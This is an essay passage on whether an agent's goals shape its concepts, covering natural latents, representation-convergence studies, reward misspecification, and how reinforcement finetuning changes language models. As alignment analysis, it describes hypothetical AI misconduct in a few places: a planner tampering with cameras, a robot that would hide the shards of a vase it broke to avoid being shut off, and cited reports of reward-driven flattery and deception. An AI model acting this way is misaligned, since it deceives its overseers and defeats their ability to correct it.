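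In *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex* (Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues, 2023), participants moved through four connected rooms to reach two goals in succession, and a cue indicated how the second goal depended on the first. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, reflected the layout of the rooms. However, the activity patterns for places that were goals on the same trial became more similar, and this distortion predicted how well people learned the task.

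Muhle-Karbe and colleagues' model explains the last result without merging the two states. In their model, the brain encodes a person's current location together with the one they are heading for. Suppose the pattern in room A is A + wB, where w is the weight on the other goal, and the pattern in room B is B + wA. The difference is then (1 − w)(A − B). With w = 0.5, the patterns are half as far apart as with w = 0, but they still identify the room perfectly, whereas a person who merged the two rooms wouldn't know which one they were in.

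Researchers can't tell compression from deletion by imaging alone. Each measurement point in an fMRI scan covers a very large number of neurons, and neurons that respond differently can produce the same total signal. A distinction that disappears from one brain region may also survive in another, as in the sensory regions in Castegnetti and colleagues' study. These studies also don't show that people plan with the compressed code. Bush and colleagues edited the routes in their Sokoban agent's memory and saw its behaviour change, but fMRI measures brain activity without changing it.

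### Temporary construals and lasting concepts

Someone who ignores an obstacle in one maze still knows what an obstacle is, and a similar shape may matter in the next maze. A construal lasts for one plan, but people know that blue shapes block the way throughout the experiment, and they could see shapes as separate objects long before it began.

Value-guided construal concerns only the first of these. The model starts with a complete list of possible effects, one for each obstacle, and selects from it. It doesn't explain why people divide the maze into those seven obstacles, and Ho and colleagues leave open how people acquire such units. Similarly, the robot in the house could be able to distinguish all 8 states but plan with only the two rooms when its goal is to reach room B. Someone watching it plan would learn that it used the two rooms, but not which other distinctions it could make.

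Barsalou's memory experiments suggest how goals might affect which concepts last. He attributes people's better recall of common categories to practice, since they use those categories often but hardly ever think about a goal-derived category such as things to save from a fire. He argues that a goal-derived category could become just as well established with enough use. A flight attendant, for example, probably doesn't have to work out what belongs in a suitcase. If Barsalou is right, people can form a lasting concept from a goal they pursue for years but retain almost nothing from one that comes up once.

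Most lasting concepts also serve many goals. The concept of a dog is useful to someone escaping a fire, planning a walk or choosing a flat, and each goal makes a different part of the concept relevant. Barsalou's own model allows for this. He suggests that the word "basketball" may always make people think of roundness, but make them think of floating only when water is nearby.

Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, go further and suggest that the stability of concepts may be an illusion. They propose that people construct every concept afresh each time they use it, from the cues available in the situation. In Barsalou's recall results, students received the same kind of cue for both types of category but remembered the common ones better, which is hard to explain unless something persists between uses. But what persists could be a set of strong associations from which people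 rebuild a slightly different concept each time. On either view, an hour-long experiment can show how a goal affects a construal, but not how years of pursuing that goal would change the associations from which a person builds it.

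## Whether capable learners converge on the same concepts whatever their goals

How far a long-held goal shapes a person's concepts is part of a broader question, which is whether capable learners with different goals will divide the same environment into the same concepts. One view is that they have no reason to, because concepts depend on goals. The other is that there are only a few good ways to divide the world, and capable learners will find them whatever their goals.

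### The case that concepts follow goals

The robots with rewards 1 and 3 can each earn the maximum reward even if one tracks only the room and the other only the lamp. They also have no neutral set of concepts to use instead, because the only partition that is safe for every reward keeps every state separate.

A learner that must save memory or data also has a reason to drop information it doesn't need to earn its own reward. If greater capability includes better compression, the concepts of learners with different goals could become less alike as the learners improve. Nayebi adds that no theorem about representations can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions that never affect whether it achieves its goals.

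Agreement between people is consistent with this view. People have similar bodies and needs, and they have to cooperate, so they share many goals.

### The case for natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from the researcher John Wentworth. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that the world has fairly low-dimensional summaries that are useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them.

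The argument starts from the fact that agents deal with most things at a distance, in space or in time. Suppose a yes-or-no fact is passed along in steps, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of flipping the record. After 20 steps the record is right 50.6 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Only information that is passed along almost without error remains available far away, and the hypothesis is that there is little of it. In a spinning gear, the jiggling of any one atom is soon lost in noise, but the speed of rotation is visible in every patch of the metal and affects everything the gear drives. A clockmaker and a saboteur therefore both need to know how fast the gear turns, even though they want different things from it.

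This directly answers the goal-relative view. The proofs about merging states allow a reward to depend on any detail of the state, but an agent with real purposes mostly cares about things that last or have effects elsewhere. If so, rewards depend on features from a small set, and the environment determines which features are in it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point to how children learn words. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to single out one meaning from all the possible ones. The child must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word, and to much the same ones as adults have. This is good evidence that people converge on the same concepts, but because people share so many goals, it doesn't show whether learners with different goals would converge too.

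### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell make part of the hypothesis precise. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations by a hidden variable, or latent. (These latents are variables in a model, and need not be the latent states of a neural network.) Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
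- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 40 per cent of the time. Someone tosses one of these coins 2,000 times, with X₁ the first thousand tosses and X₂ the second thousand. Given the kind of coin, the first batch carries no information about the second, so the kind mediates between them. Either batch also reveals the kind, because the majority of a thousand tosses will indicate the wrong kind less than once in a hundred million tries. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent, to a very good approximation.

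Bob's latent could instead be the complete list of the first thousand tosses, which also makes the two batches independent. The kind of coin can still be worked out from that list, and the theorem guarantees that the same holds for any latent Bob could use. Because the batches are independent once Bob's latent is known, the latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share. That includes the kind of coin, since each batch reveals it.

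The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of his only if each batch alone determines hers, which is the redundancy condition. Two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so they carry the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. No batch reveals the exact bias, but two batches of a thousand tosses usually agree on which side came up more often. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about which side is the majority in the other is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The same limit applies to any other latent variable that makes the batches independent. An agent can therefore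 count on other agents knowing which side came up more often, but not on their knowing the exact bias.

Some observations have no natural latent. If two yes-or-no sensors agree 90 per cent of the time, the only latent that each sensor determines with certainty on its own is a constant, which leaves the 0.53 bits of information they share unexplained. Using one sensor's reading as the latent explains all the shared information, but the other sensor then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that reading. How often the real world resembles the coins rather than the sensors is an empirical question.

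### Where the reward comes back in

Rewards don't appear in the theorem, but it assumes that both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both models fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. A reward can undermine the first assumption. For example, the robot that loses no reward by believing the lamp is always on makes different predictions about the lamp than a robot that watches it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their concepts of the lamp have anything in common.

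Even when agents agree on every prediction, a natural latent may not be what a reward requires. Let X₁ be the full state of the house now and X₂ its state ten steps later, with the robot waiting in between. The room and the vase stay as they were, while the lamp switches on or off at random. The natural latent is therefore the room and the state of the vase, which together satisfy both conditions for a natural latent exactly. A robot with reward 1 does not need half of that latent. A robot that earns reward for waiting while the lamp is on and walking while it is off needs only the state of the lamp, the one variable the latent omits.

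The exception isn't confined to invented robots, though Wentworth could fairly answer that it is odd to reward an agent for reacting to something that leaves no trace a moment later. A trader who profits from price movements that vanish within a second is in much the same position.

Critics have also objected that the definition depends on how the agents split the world into variables. For example, two particles might both be about a metre to the left of a line or both about a metre to the right, with small, independent, normally distributed offsets of equal variance. If the variables are the two positions, the side of the line is a natural latent. The midpoint and the gap between the particles describe the pair equally well, but they are independent of each other, so the natural latent is trivial. Wentworth replies that space and causation strongly favour splitting the world into variables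 that each describe one place. This rules out many contrived descriptions, but it is less convincing against the midpoint and gap, which physicists routinely use.

Wentworth accepts another objection, that the theorems concern information and don't cover how an agent encodes it. If Bob's latent stored the kind of coin in encrypted form, the latent would still determine the kind of coin, but Alice couldn't read it in any reasonable time. People who hope to find familiar concepts inside an AI system need the stronger claim that its latents are easy to translate into ours.

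Earlier versions of the theory also relied on the information that survives at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters across a workshop but not in another galaxy, so it too is lost at a great enough distance. The newer theorems avoid this problem because they hold even with small errors, and X₁ and X₂ can be as close together as one likes. But someone still has to choose which two parts of the world to compare, and an agent's goals may well influence that choice. For example, a clockmaker compares the gear with the hands of the clock, while a metallurgist compares one grain of the metal with the next.

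### Agents that face the same tests

Nayebi proves a different kind of convergence, based on what agents can do. As in his other results, an agent remembers its history and, in each test, bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. A history counts as "yes" for a test if the event's probability is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and "undecided" in between. (Here γ is a margin of confidence, not the discount factor.) A history's decision profile is the list of its labels over all tests.

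Nayebi's corollary applies to two agents if:

1. Both have vanishing average regret on the same family of tests and the same pairs of histories.
2. Both have minimal memories, meaning that histories with the same profile always lead to the same memory state.
3. For any two histories with different profiles, the family includes, with positive probability, a test on which one is a "yes" and the other a "no".

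Each agent's memory then groups the histories exactly as the profiles do, so the two memories differ only in their labels. Low regret prevents the agents from merging histories that require opposite bets, and minimality prevents them from separating any others.

Suppose the robot's house is dark, so the robot must remember which room it is in and whether it heard the vase break. If two agents have to bet on both questions, each needs four memory states, and their memories match. If one agent bets only on the room and the other only on the vase, each needs two. Both can bet perfectly with the fewest possible states, yet neither memory can be worked out from the other. So, as the goal-relative view would predict, the corollary supports convergence between agents with different rewards only to the extent that those rewards depend on the same distinctions.

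The third condition is also more demanding than it looks. Suppose there is one test and three histories, after which the event has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. All bets are equally good after the middle history, so one agent can merge it with the first history and another can merge it with the last. Both agents have zero regret and make no unnecessary splits, but their partitions differ. The corollary doesn't cover this case because there is no test with a confident answer after the middle history. Such borderline cases must be common in practice.

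Real networks also aren't minimal. In Vakalis's models, for example, the distractor stayed readable. This excess detail violates the corollary's second condition, but it can make two agents more alike if both keep the same irrelevant details.

### What similarity scores measure

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They gave 1,024 pictures to a vision network and the pictures' captions to a language model, then measured how similarly the two networks arranged the 1,024 items. The more capable the language model was, the more similar the arrangements were.

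The mutual nearest neighbours score is the average share of an item's 10 closest items in one network that are also among its 10 closest in the other. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 1 per cent. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the networks' complete tables of similarities between items, so it depends on the overall arrangement as well as on which items are closest to each other.

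Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher scores partly by chance. With a fixed number of items, CKA between unrelated vectors rises as the vectors get longer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and set a threshold that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores would exceed:

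calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the score is below the threshold

The correction turns a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.2. Across 204 pairs of networks, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours.

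You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, since CKA is both more global than the neighbour score and more sensitive to exact distances. They built a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counts the links two models share. This score also rose with ability after calibration. Agreement weakened when the researchers required the lengths of shared links to match as well. But their length test is so strict that, at the middle of the three settings they highlight, a link 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other counts for less than a thousandth of a full match. Models could fail this test and still have broadly similar geometry.

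Measured agreement also depends on the number of items compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased this number from 1,024 to millions and found that agreement on a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours dropped between vision and language networks, but not between networks of the same kind. Agreement on the nearest 1 per cent of items stayed stable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because 10 neighbours out of a million are a much more select group than 10 out of a thousand. Both findings are consistent with vision and language networks agreeing that a photograph of a terrier belongs with other dogs, but not on which ten dogs it most resembles. That coarse agreement may be what matters for a claim about shared concepts.

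Some of the similarity between models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialised models were more alike than trained ones. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and didn't extend to the later computations that turn it into a decision. One would expect a goal to affect those later computations most.

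An average can also hide a difference between two networks on the distinction that matters. If 10 of the 1,024 pictures show a broken vase and those 10 have completely different neighbours in the two networks, the score falls by only about 0.01.

### Prediction and reward

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that learned to predict. The language models predict text, and the vision networks learned to name what is in a picture, fill in missing patches, match pictures with captions or recognise altered copies of a picture. These objectives differ, but none rewards a network for changing the world in a particular way. Language models that predict similar text also face much the same family of tests. Under Nayebi's corollary, we would therefore expect some convergence among them even if concepts depend entirely on goals, so the scores fit both views.

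A more informative experiment would train agents on different rewards in one environment and compare their latent states. In the hallway, the exit-seeker can merge each row of five cells, and the wall-seeker can merge each column of twenty. If both networks did this, a cell's four nearest neighbours would be the rest of its row for the exit-seeker and cells from its column for the wall-seeker. The two sets would not overlap, so the score would be 0, below the 4 per cent expected by chance. If both networks also had to reconstruct their view of the hallway, each cell's neighbours might be almost the same in both. The experiment would therefore need agents with and without a reconstruction loss, and untrained networks as a baseline.

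Vakalis's experiments are a partial substitute. The number of prediction targets affected how much a model learned about the underlying variables, except when those variables were plainly visible and the model had to reconstruct every frame. I take this as a sign that goals shape concepts most where reward is the main source of learning, and that a large amount of shared prediction can hide their influence.

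### Knowledge that serves many goals

The best argument for convergence between agents with different rewards is that different ends often require the same means. If the robot ran on a battery, it would need to track the charge whether its goal was to reach room B or to walk whenever the lamp was off. The pawn-promoting chess agent needs a safe king, just as an ordinary player does. The more varied each agent's goals, the more of this common knowledge it would need. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that two agents that do well enough at all goals up to some depth both encode the environment's transition probabilities, whichever of those goals they pursue.

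The argument works well for knowledge about means, but it has several gaps. Having varied goals helps agents converge only if their goals depend on some of the same things. With 20 extra lamps in the house, one agent could face thousands of goals about the first ten and another could face thousands about the other ten. Both would be versatile, but their goals would involve none of the same lamps.

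A long horizon doesn't guarantee that learners converge on the same concepts either. A robot rewarded only for being in room B can ignore the vase unless the vase affects whether it can get there or stay there, as the shards on the floor did. A robot rewarded only for staying in the room where it starts can ignore even its battery, because it will stay there if the battery runs down.

Learners who share transition probabilities can also have different concepts. Alice and Bob can agree on every prediction about the coin while one thinks in terms of kinds of coin and the other in terms of lists of tosses. Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's model if a natural latent exists. Without one, as with the two unreliable sensors, they may make the same predictions but have no simple way to translate between their concepts.

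Finally, agents that use the same means can still have different ends. The pawn-promoting agent and the ordinary player would still value drawn endgames differently. The argument gives no reason to expect convergence on a concept that matters only as part of an agent's final goal, because pursuing other goals doesn't require that concept.

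## What follows for AI systems whose goals differ from human purposes

If an AI system's goals differ from a person's, the concepts it lacks could include some of the things the person values. The argument for this concern has four steps:

1. The distinctions an agent needs depend on its reward.
2. The reward that shapes an AI system's behaviour differs from what people want.
3. Training discards distinctions that the reward doesn't need.
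4. An AI system may therefore lack distinctions that people care about.

### How well each step holds

The proofs about merging states establish the first step of the argument, but they don't rule out that agents with opposite goals need the same distinctions. An AI system whose goals were directly opposed to ours could therefore have all our concepts. The argument applies only when a system's reward ignores something people value and that thing doesn't affect the reward indirectly.

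The claim that rewards differ from what people want is well supported. Recommendation systems, for example, often rank articles and videos by measures of engagement, although people also care about truthfulness and spending their time well (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*). *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts between people, which can't cover every situation, and argues that the gaps are fundamental rather than a result of poor engineering. People fill many of these gaps with shared norms. A removal worker knows not to break a vase to save a few seconds, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. The paper argues that AI systems will need a similar ability to penalize actions that a community considers wrong. A robot can't penalize breaking a vase unless it distinguishes broken vases from intact ones.

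The theorems only permit an agent to drop unneeded distinctions, so the claim that training discards them is empirical. Vakalis's experiments support the claim, except where the network learned more than its targets required by reconstructing plainly visible details. The claim is therefore most plausible for a small system that learns from little besides its reward, and researchers have to check whether it holds for other systems.

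### Reading out information that a system never kept

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a predictor that forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The predictor may contain information about the tampering even if the predicted pictures look fine. The problem is how to get this information out of the predictor.

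A fact can be read from a robot's latent state only if the state encodes it. If the state is identical whether a vase is intact or broken, every method of reading it gives the same answer in both cases. If half of all vases are broken, no method can be right more than half the time. The information has to come from somewhere else, such as a stored recording or a second camera.

A simple probe can fail whether information is missing or only difficult to read, so its failure doesn't show which is true. Researchers could instead give the network two images that differ only in the vase and compare the complete latent states. Any difference means some trace of the vase remains, and networks rarely turn two different images into exactly the same numbers. But the trace may be useless in practice if a change in the lighting alters the latent state a thousand times as much.

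### Corrections that a system can't express

A robot that earns reward only for being in room B needs just two states, one for each room. If its owner later wants it to avoid breaking the vase, they can't add a penalty for every step with a broken vase, because the two states don't record whether the vase is broken. The owner can change only six rewards, one for each of the three actions in each room.

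The owner can partly solve this problem by penalizing walking. With γ = 0.9, walking from room A is worth only 0.22 more than the detour, so a penalty above 0.22 makes the robot take the detour. This works only because walking always breaks the vase. The robot will also take the detour needlessly when the vase is already broken. If the vase were sometimes safely on a shelf, the owner would have no way to tell the robot that it could walk then.

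Feedback after the event can have a worse effect. Suppose the robot starts each day in room A with an intact vase and always walks to room B. The owner subtracts 2 from its reward for every step it spends in room B with a broken vase. In the robot's experience, every step in room B now gives a reward of −1, so it learns to stay in room A, although the owner wanted it to take more care on the way. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), which proposes a common framework for comparing representations, warns of this kind of mistake. The features that designers build into a robot's representation help only if they are the right ones. Otherwise the robot may misinterpret people's guidance.

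If a robot's neural network doesn't track a vase, further training can often teach it to, as long as its input still shows the vase and its encoder isn't frozen. The owner then needs new data and more training time, whereas a robot that already tracked the vase would have needed only a change to its reward.

### Leaving valued things out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy reward depends on only J < L of them. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. Limited resources restrict the possible states to those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. All three functions are continuous, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot gradually changes the world to push the proxy towards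 its highest possible value, or upwards without limit if it has none.

Their first theorem is that if the state of the world settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

This outcome isn't always worse than the starting point. A stronger theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls to any given level u or below, however low u is:

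- For every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without compactness, this guarantee doesn't hold for every proxy. For example, suppose there are two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed 0. If utility is x + y, the robot can raise x and lower y by a million each without loss to the person. The set of acceptable states is then unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply. If utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, each additional unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. Moving from (0, 0) to (5, −5) lowers utility from −2 to about −148, and moving further in that direction lowers it without limit.

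The paper's main example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. The table shows one possible course of events if no attribute can fall below 0.

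| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point for the person | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system is beneficial at first, so the designers would see no warning in early results. The eventual loss is small here because nothing can fall below 0, and the damage to the vase is also limited because a broken vase can't get much worse.

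The theorem holds regardless of what the robot represents. Even a system with a perfect model of the community's well-being would reduce that well-being to zero if doing so increased the proxy. But the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose depend on what the robot represents. One is to require the robot to keep all the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain for the person. A robot that doesn't track the vase can't follow this rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the requirement difficult because the set of omitted attributes is probably large and unknown.

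Their other remedy is for the person to update the proxy regularly, each time including the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the gain in utility from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the system. The guarantee assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't interfere with them. The person must also be able to name any attribute in a new proxy, which brings back the problem of corrections that the robot can't express.

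### Carrying a goal over to new concepts

A system may also replace the concepts in which its designers defined its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, the goal no longer has a definite meaning. The "ontology" in the paper's title is the set of states or things that a model contains.

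De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of those old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find a good translation, his method also builds a map from old states to new ones and adjusts both maps so that each model can approximate the other's predictions. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Both models should also predict similar sensor readings. The method resembles bisimulation but allows approximate matches and doesn't use the reward.

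In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle cell almost equally with the two old inner cells. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and the other cells had a value of 0, as one would hope.

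The translation is less clear for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the second of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is reasonable if the designer meant "one step from the left-hand end", but if the designer meant "a third of the way along", the right place is somewhere between those two cells. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old model, and nothing in the dynamics or the sensor readings shows which one the designer meant.

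De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. He also considers defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which remain meaningful when the model changes, but rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what people want. The planner described by Christiano and colleagues has this weakness, since it may tamper with the cameras.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An online discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, asks whether an automatic method could learn this mapping from a limited set of factual questions and answers. If the method could safely extend human concepts to new cases, it would need some information about human values that nobody had put into the data. One reply is that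 this information could come from assumptions about how the concepts generalise. In the corridor example, such an assumption would have to favour "one step from the end" over "a third of the way along", or the reverse.

### Systems that have to deal with people

The strongest reply to the four-step argument is that people react to what happens to the things they value. An AI system that has to predict people or work with them therefore has a reason to represent those things, even if its reward function doesn't include them.

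For example, suppose that once the vase is broken, a resident has a 10 per cent chance at each step of noticing and switching the robot off for good. Walking directly to room B is then worth about 4.7 instead of 9, while the detour is still worth 8.78. A robot that earns reward only for being in room B now needs to track the vase, and it takes the detour.

This reply is convincing for values that people act on in ways that affect the system. It is weaker for harm that nobody notices or that falls on people with no influence over the system. It also shows only that the system will represent what people value. If the robot could sweep up the pieces before anyone saw them, walking would be worth 9 again, so it would break the vase and hide the pieces. To know to hide them, it would need to understand that the resident cares about the vase. A better model of people can therefore make a system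 either more careful or better at avoiding the consequences of its actions.

Even so, it helps if the system represents the vase, because people can then try to read the vase's condition from the system's latent state and can add a penalty for damage. Until they add that penalty, the reward remains incomplete.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers first train large language models to predict a broad range of text, much of it about things people value. They then train the models further, often with reinforcement learning. Many of the rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. If training discards whatever isn't needed to earn the reward, this later training should erode much of what the models learned from text.

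*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning and found that most of the weights had not changed. Those that did change were spread across almost all parts of the network. In two further experiments, training only those weights produced nearly the same model as training all of them. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, changed most of the weights.

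However, much of this pattern comes from how the weights are stored. To save memory, developers often use the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 0.5 can't register a change of less than about 0.002. Reinforcement learning typically makes smaller updates than supervised fine-tuning, so rounding removes more of them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in a more precise format. The models performed equally well, but they no longer had unchanged weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a stricter test for unchanged weights that accounts for the format, and still found a large difference between the two kinds of training.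 That result shows that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes, but not that it leaves most of the network unchanged.

The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to what a model has lost. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills. As the model improved at the new task, its other skills stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning. The best predictor of the decline was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In a small image-classification test, this accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of weight change.

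Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and that B and C are both correct. Keeping only the correct answers gives B 75 per cent of the time and C 25 per cent, which is the closest the model can get to its original behaviour while always being right. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use C would move it much further. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the closest solution. In the image test, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so it is this closeness, rather than reward itself, that protects the model's skills. A reward that required very different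 behaviour could therefore still cause a lot of forgetting.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained models on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. They compared the models' internal activity using a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of several models with one set of features, many of which people can interpret. Most features were common to the original and retrained models, but supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised ones, while reinforcement learning made more limited changes.

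In the study most relevant to human values, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths or programming. They tested 15 aspects of behaviour unrelated to those tasks, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and power-seeking, and measured how clearly the models' internal activity separated good and bad behaviour for seven concepts. Reinforcement learning preserved this separation, but supervised fine-tuning weakened it.

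| Measure | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged weights (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Unchanged weights, stricter test (*The Path Not Taken*) | 36–92% | typically 0.6–18.8% |
| Score on a test of common sense, 77.6 before training (Shi and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model) | 76.1 | 30.1 |
| Average change in alignment measures (Elcock and colleagues) | 1.53 points | 4.96 points |

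These results are evidence against the claim that training discards what the reward doesn't need, at least for pretrained language models. But the internal studies used fairly small models and mostly rewarded correct answers in maths or programming. Elcock and colleagues cite earlier work in which exploitable rewards led to flattery and deception. Longer training may also change more, since *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues.

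A model can also keep a concept but use it less. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the same set of features while a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on maths. The changes were small and largest in the late layers. Features for arithmetic symbols and answer layout became more active, while features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. When the researchers artificially strengthened the amplified features in the original model, its rate of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after actual reinforcement learning. They also examined 29 problems that a related model solved only after training, and found that its original version could solve all of them within 64 attempts. The training had mainly made existing abilities more reliable, although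 a longer run also modestly improved reasoning.

Reinforcement learning may sometimes also add new features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports that steering one feature exclusive to the retrained model was enough to produce the maximum effect on its tool use. However, the method reserves some features for each model in advance, so it would tend to find exclusive features even if the original model had similar ones.

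### Keeping the distinctions people care about

The most direct remedy is to give a system more to predict. If the robot also had to predict whether the vase was intact, it would need four states instead of two, even though its reward would be the same. Vakalis's results suggest that networks respond to additional targets in this way. The weakness is that someone has to think of the vase beforehand.

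Reconstruction avoids this problem because the system has to reproduce everything its sensors record. It can preserve details that nobody thought to list, but it might lose small ones, such as a crack in a vase, just as the ball disappeared from the decoded pictures of Breakout. It also can't preserve anything the sensors don't detect.

Developers can penalise a pretrained model for moving away from its original behaviour. When Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning in two of their models, the average change in alignment measures fell from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. But the penalty also reversed some improvements, because it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour whether that was good or bad.

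Another approach is to learn from people which distinctions matter. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) proposes that robots first learn a good representation from human input and only then use it to learn particular tasks. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers should explicitly aim for agreement with human representations. For example, a robot carrying a coffee mug may need to consider the mug's angle as well as the efficiency of its own movements.

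The evidence for this approach is still limited. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) notes that earlier methods mostly relied on hand-defined features or simple inputs such as positions. A reward for each image can shape a visual representation, but this is circular if the goal is to learn what people would reward. The paper instead uses people's preferences to align the visual representation of a camera-equipped robot.

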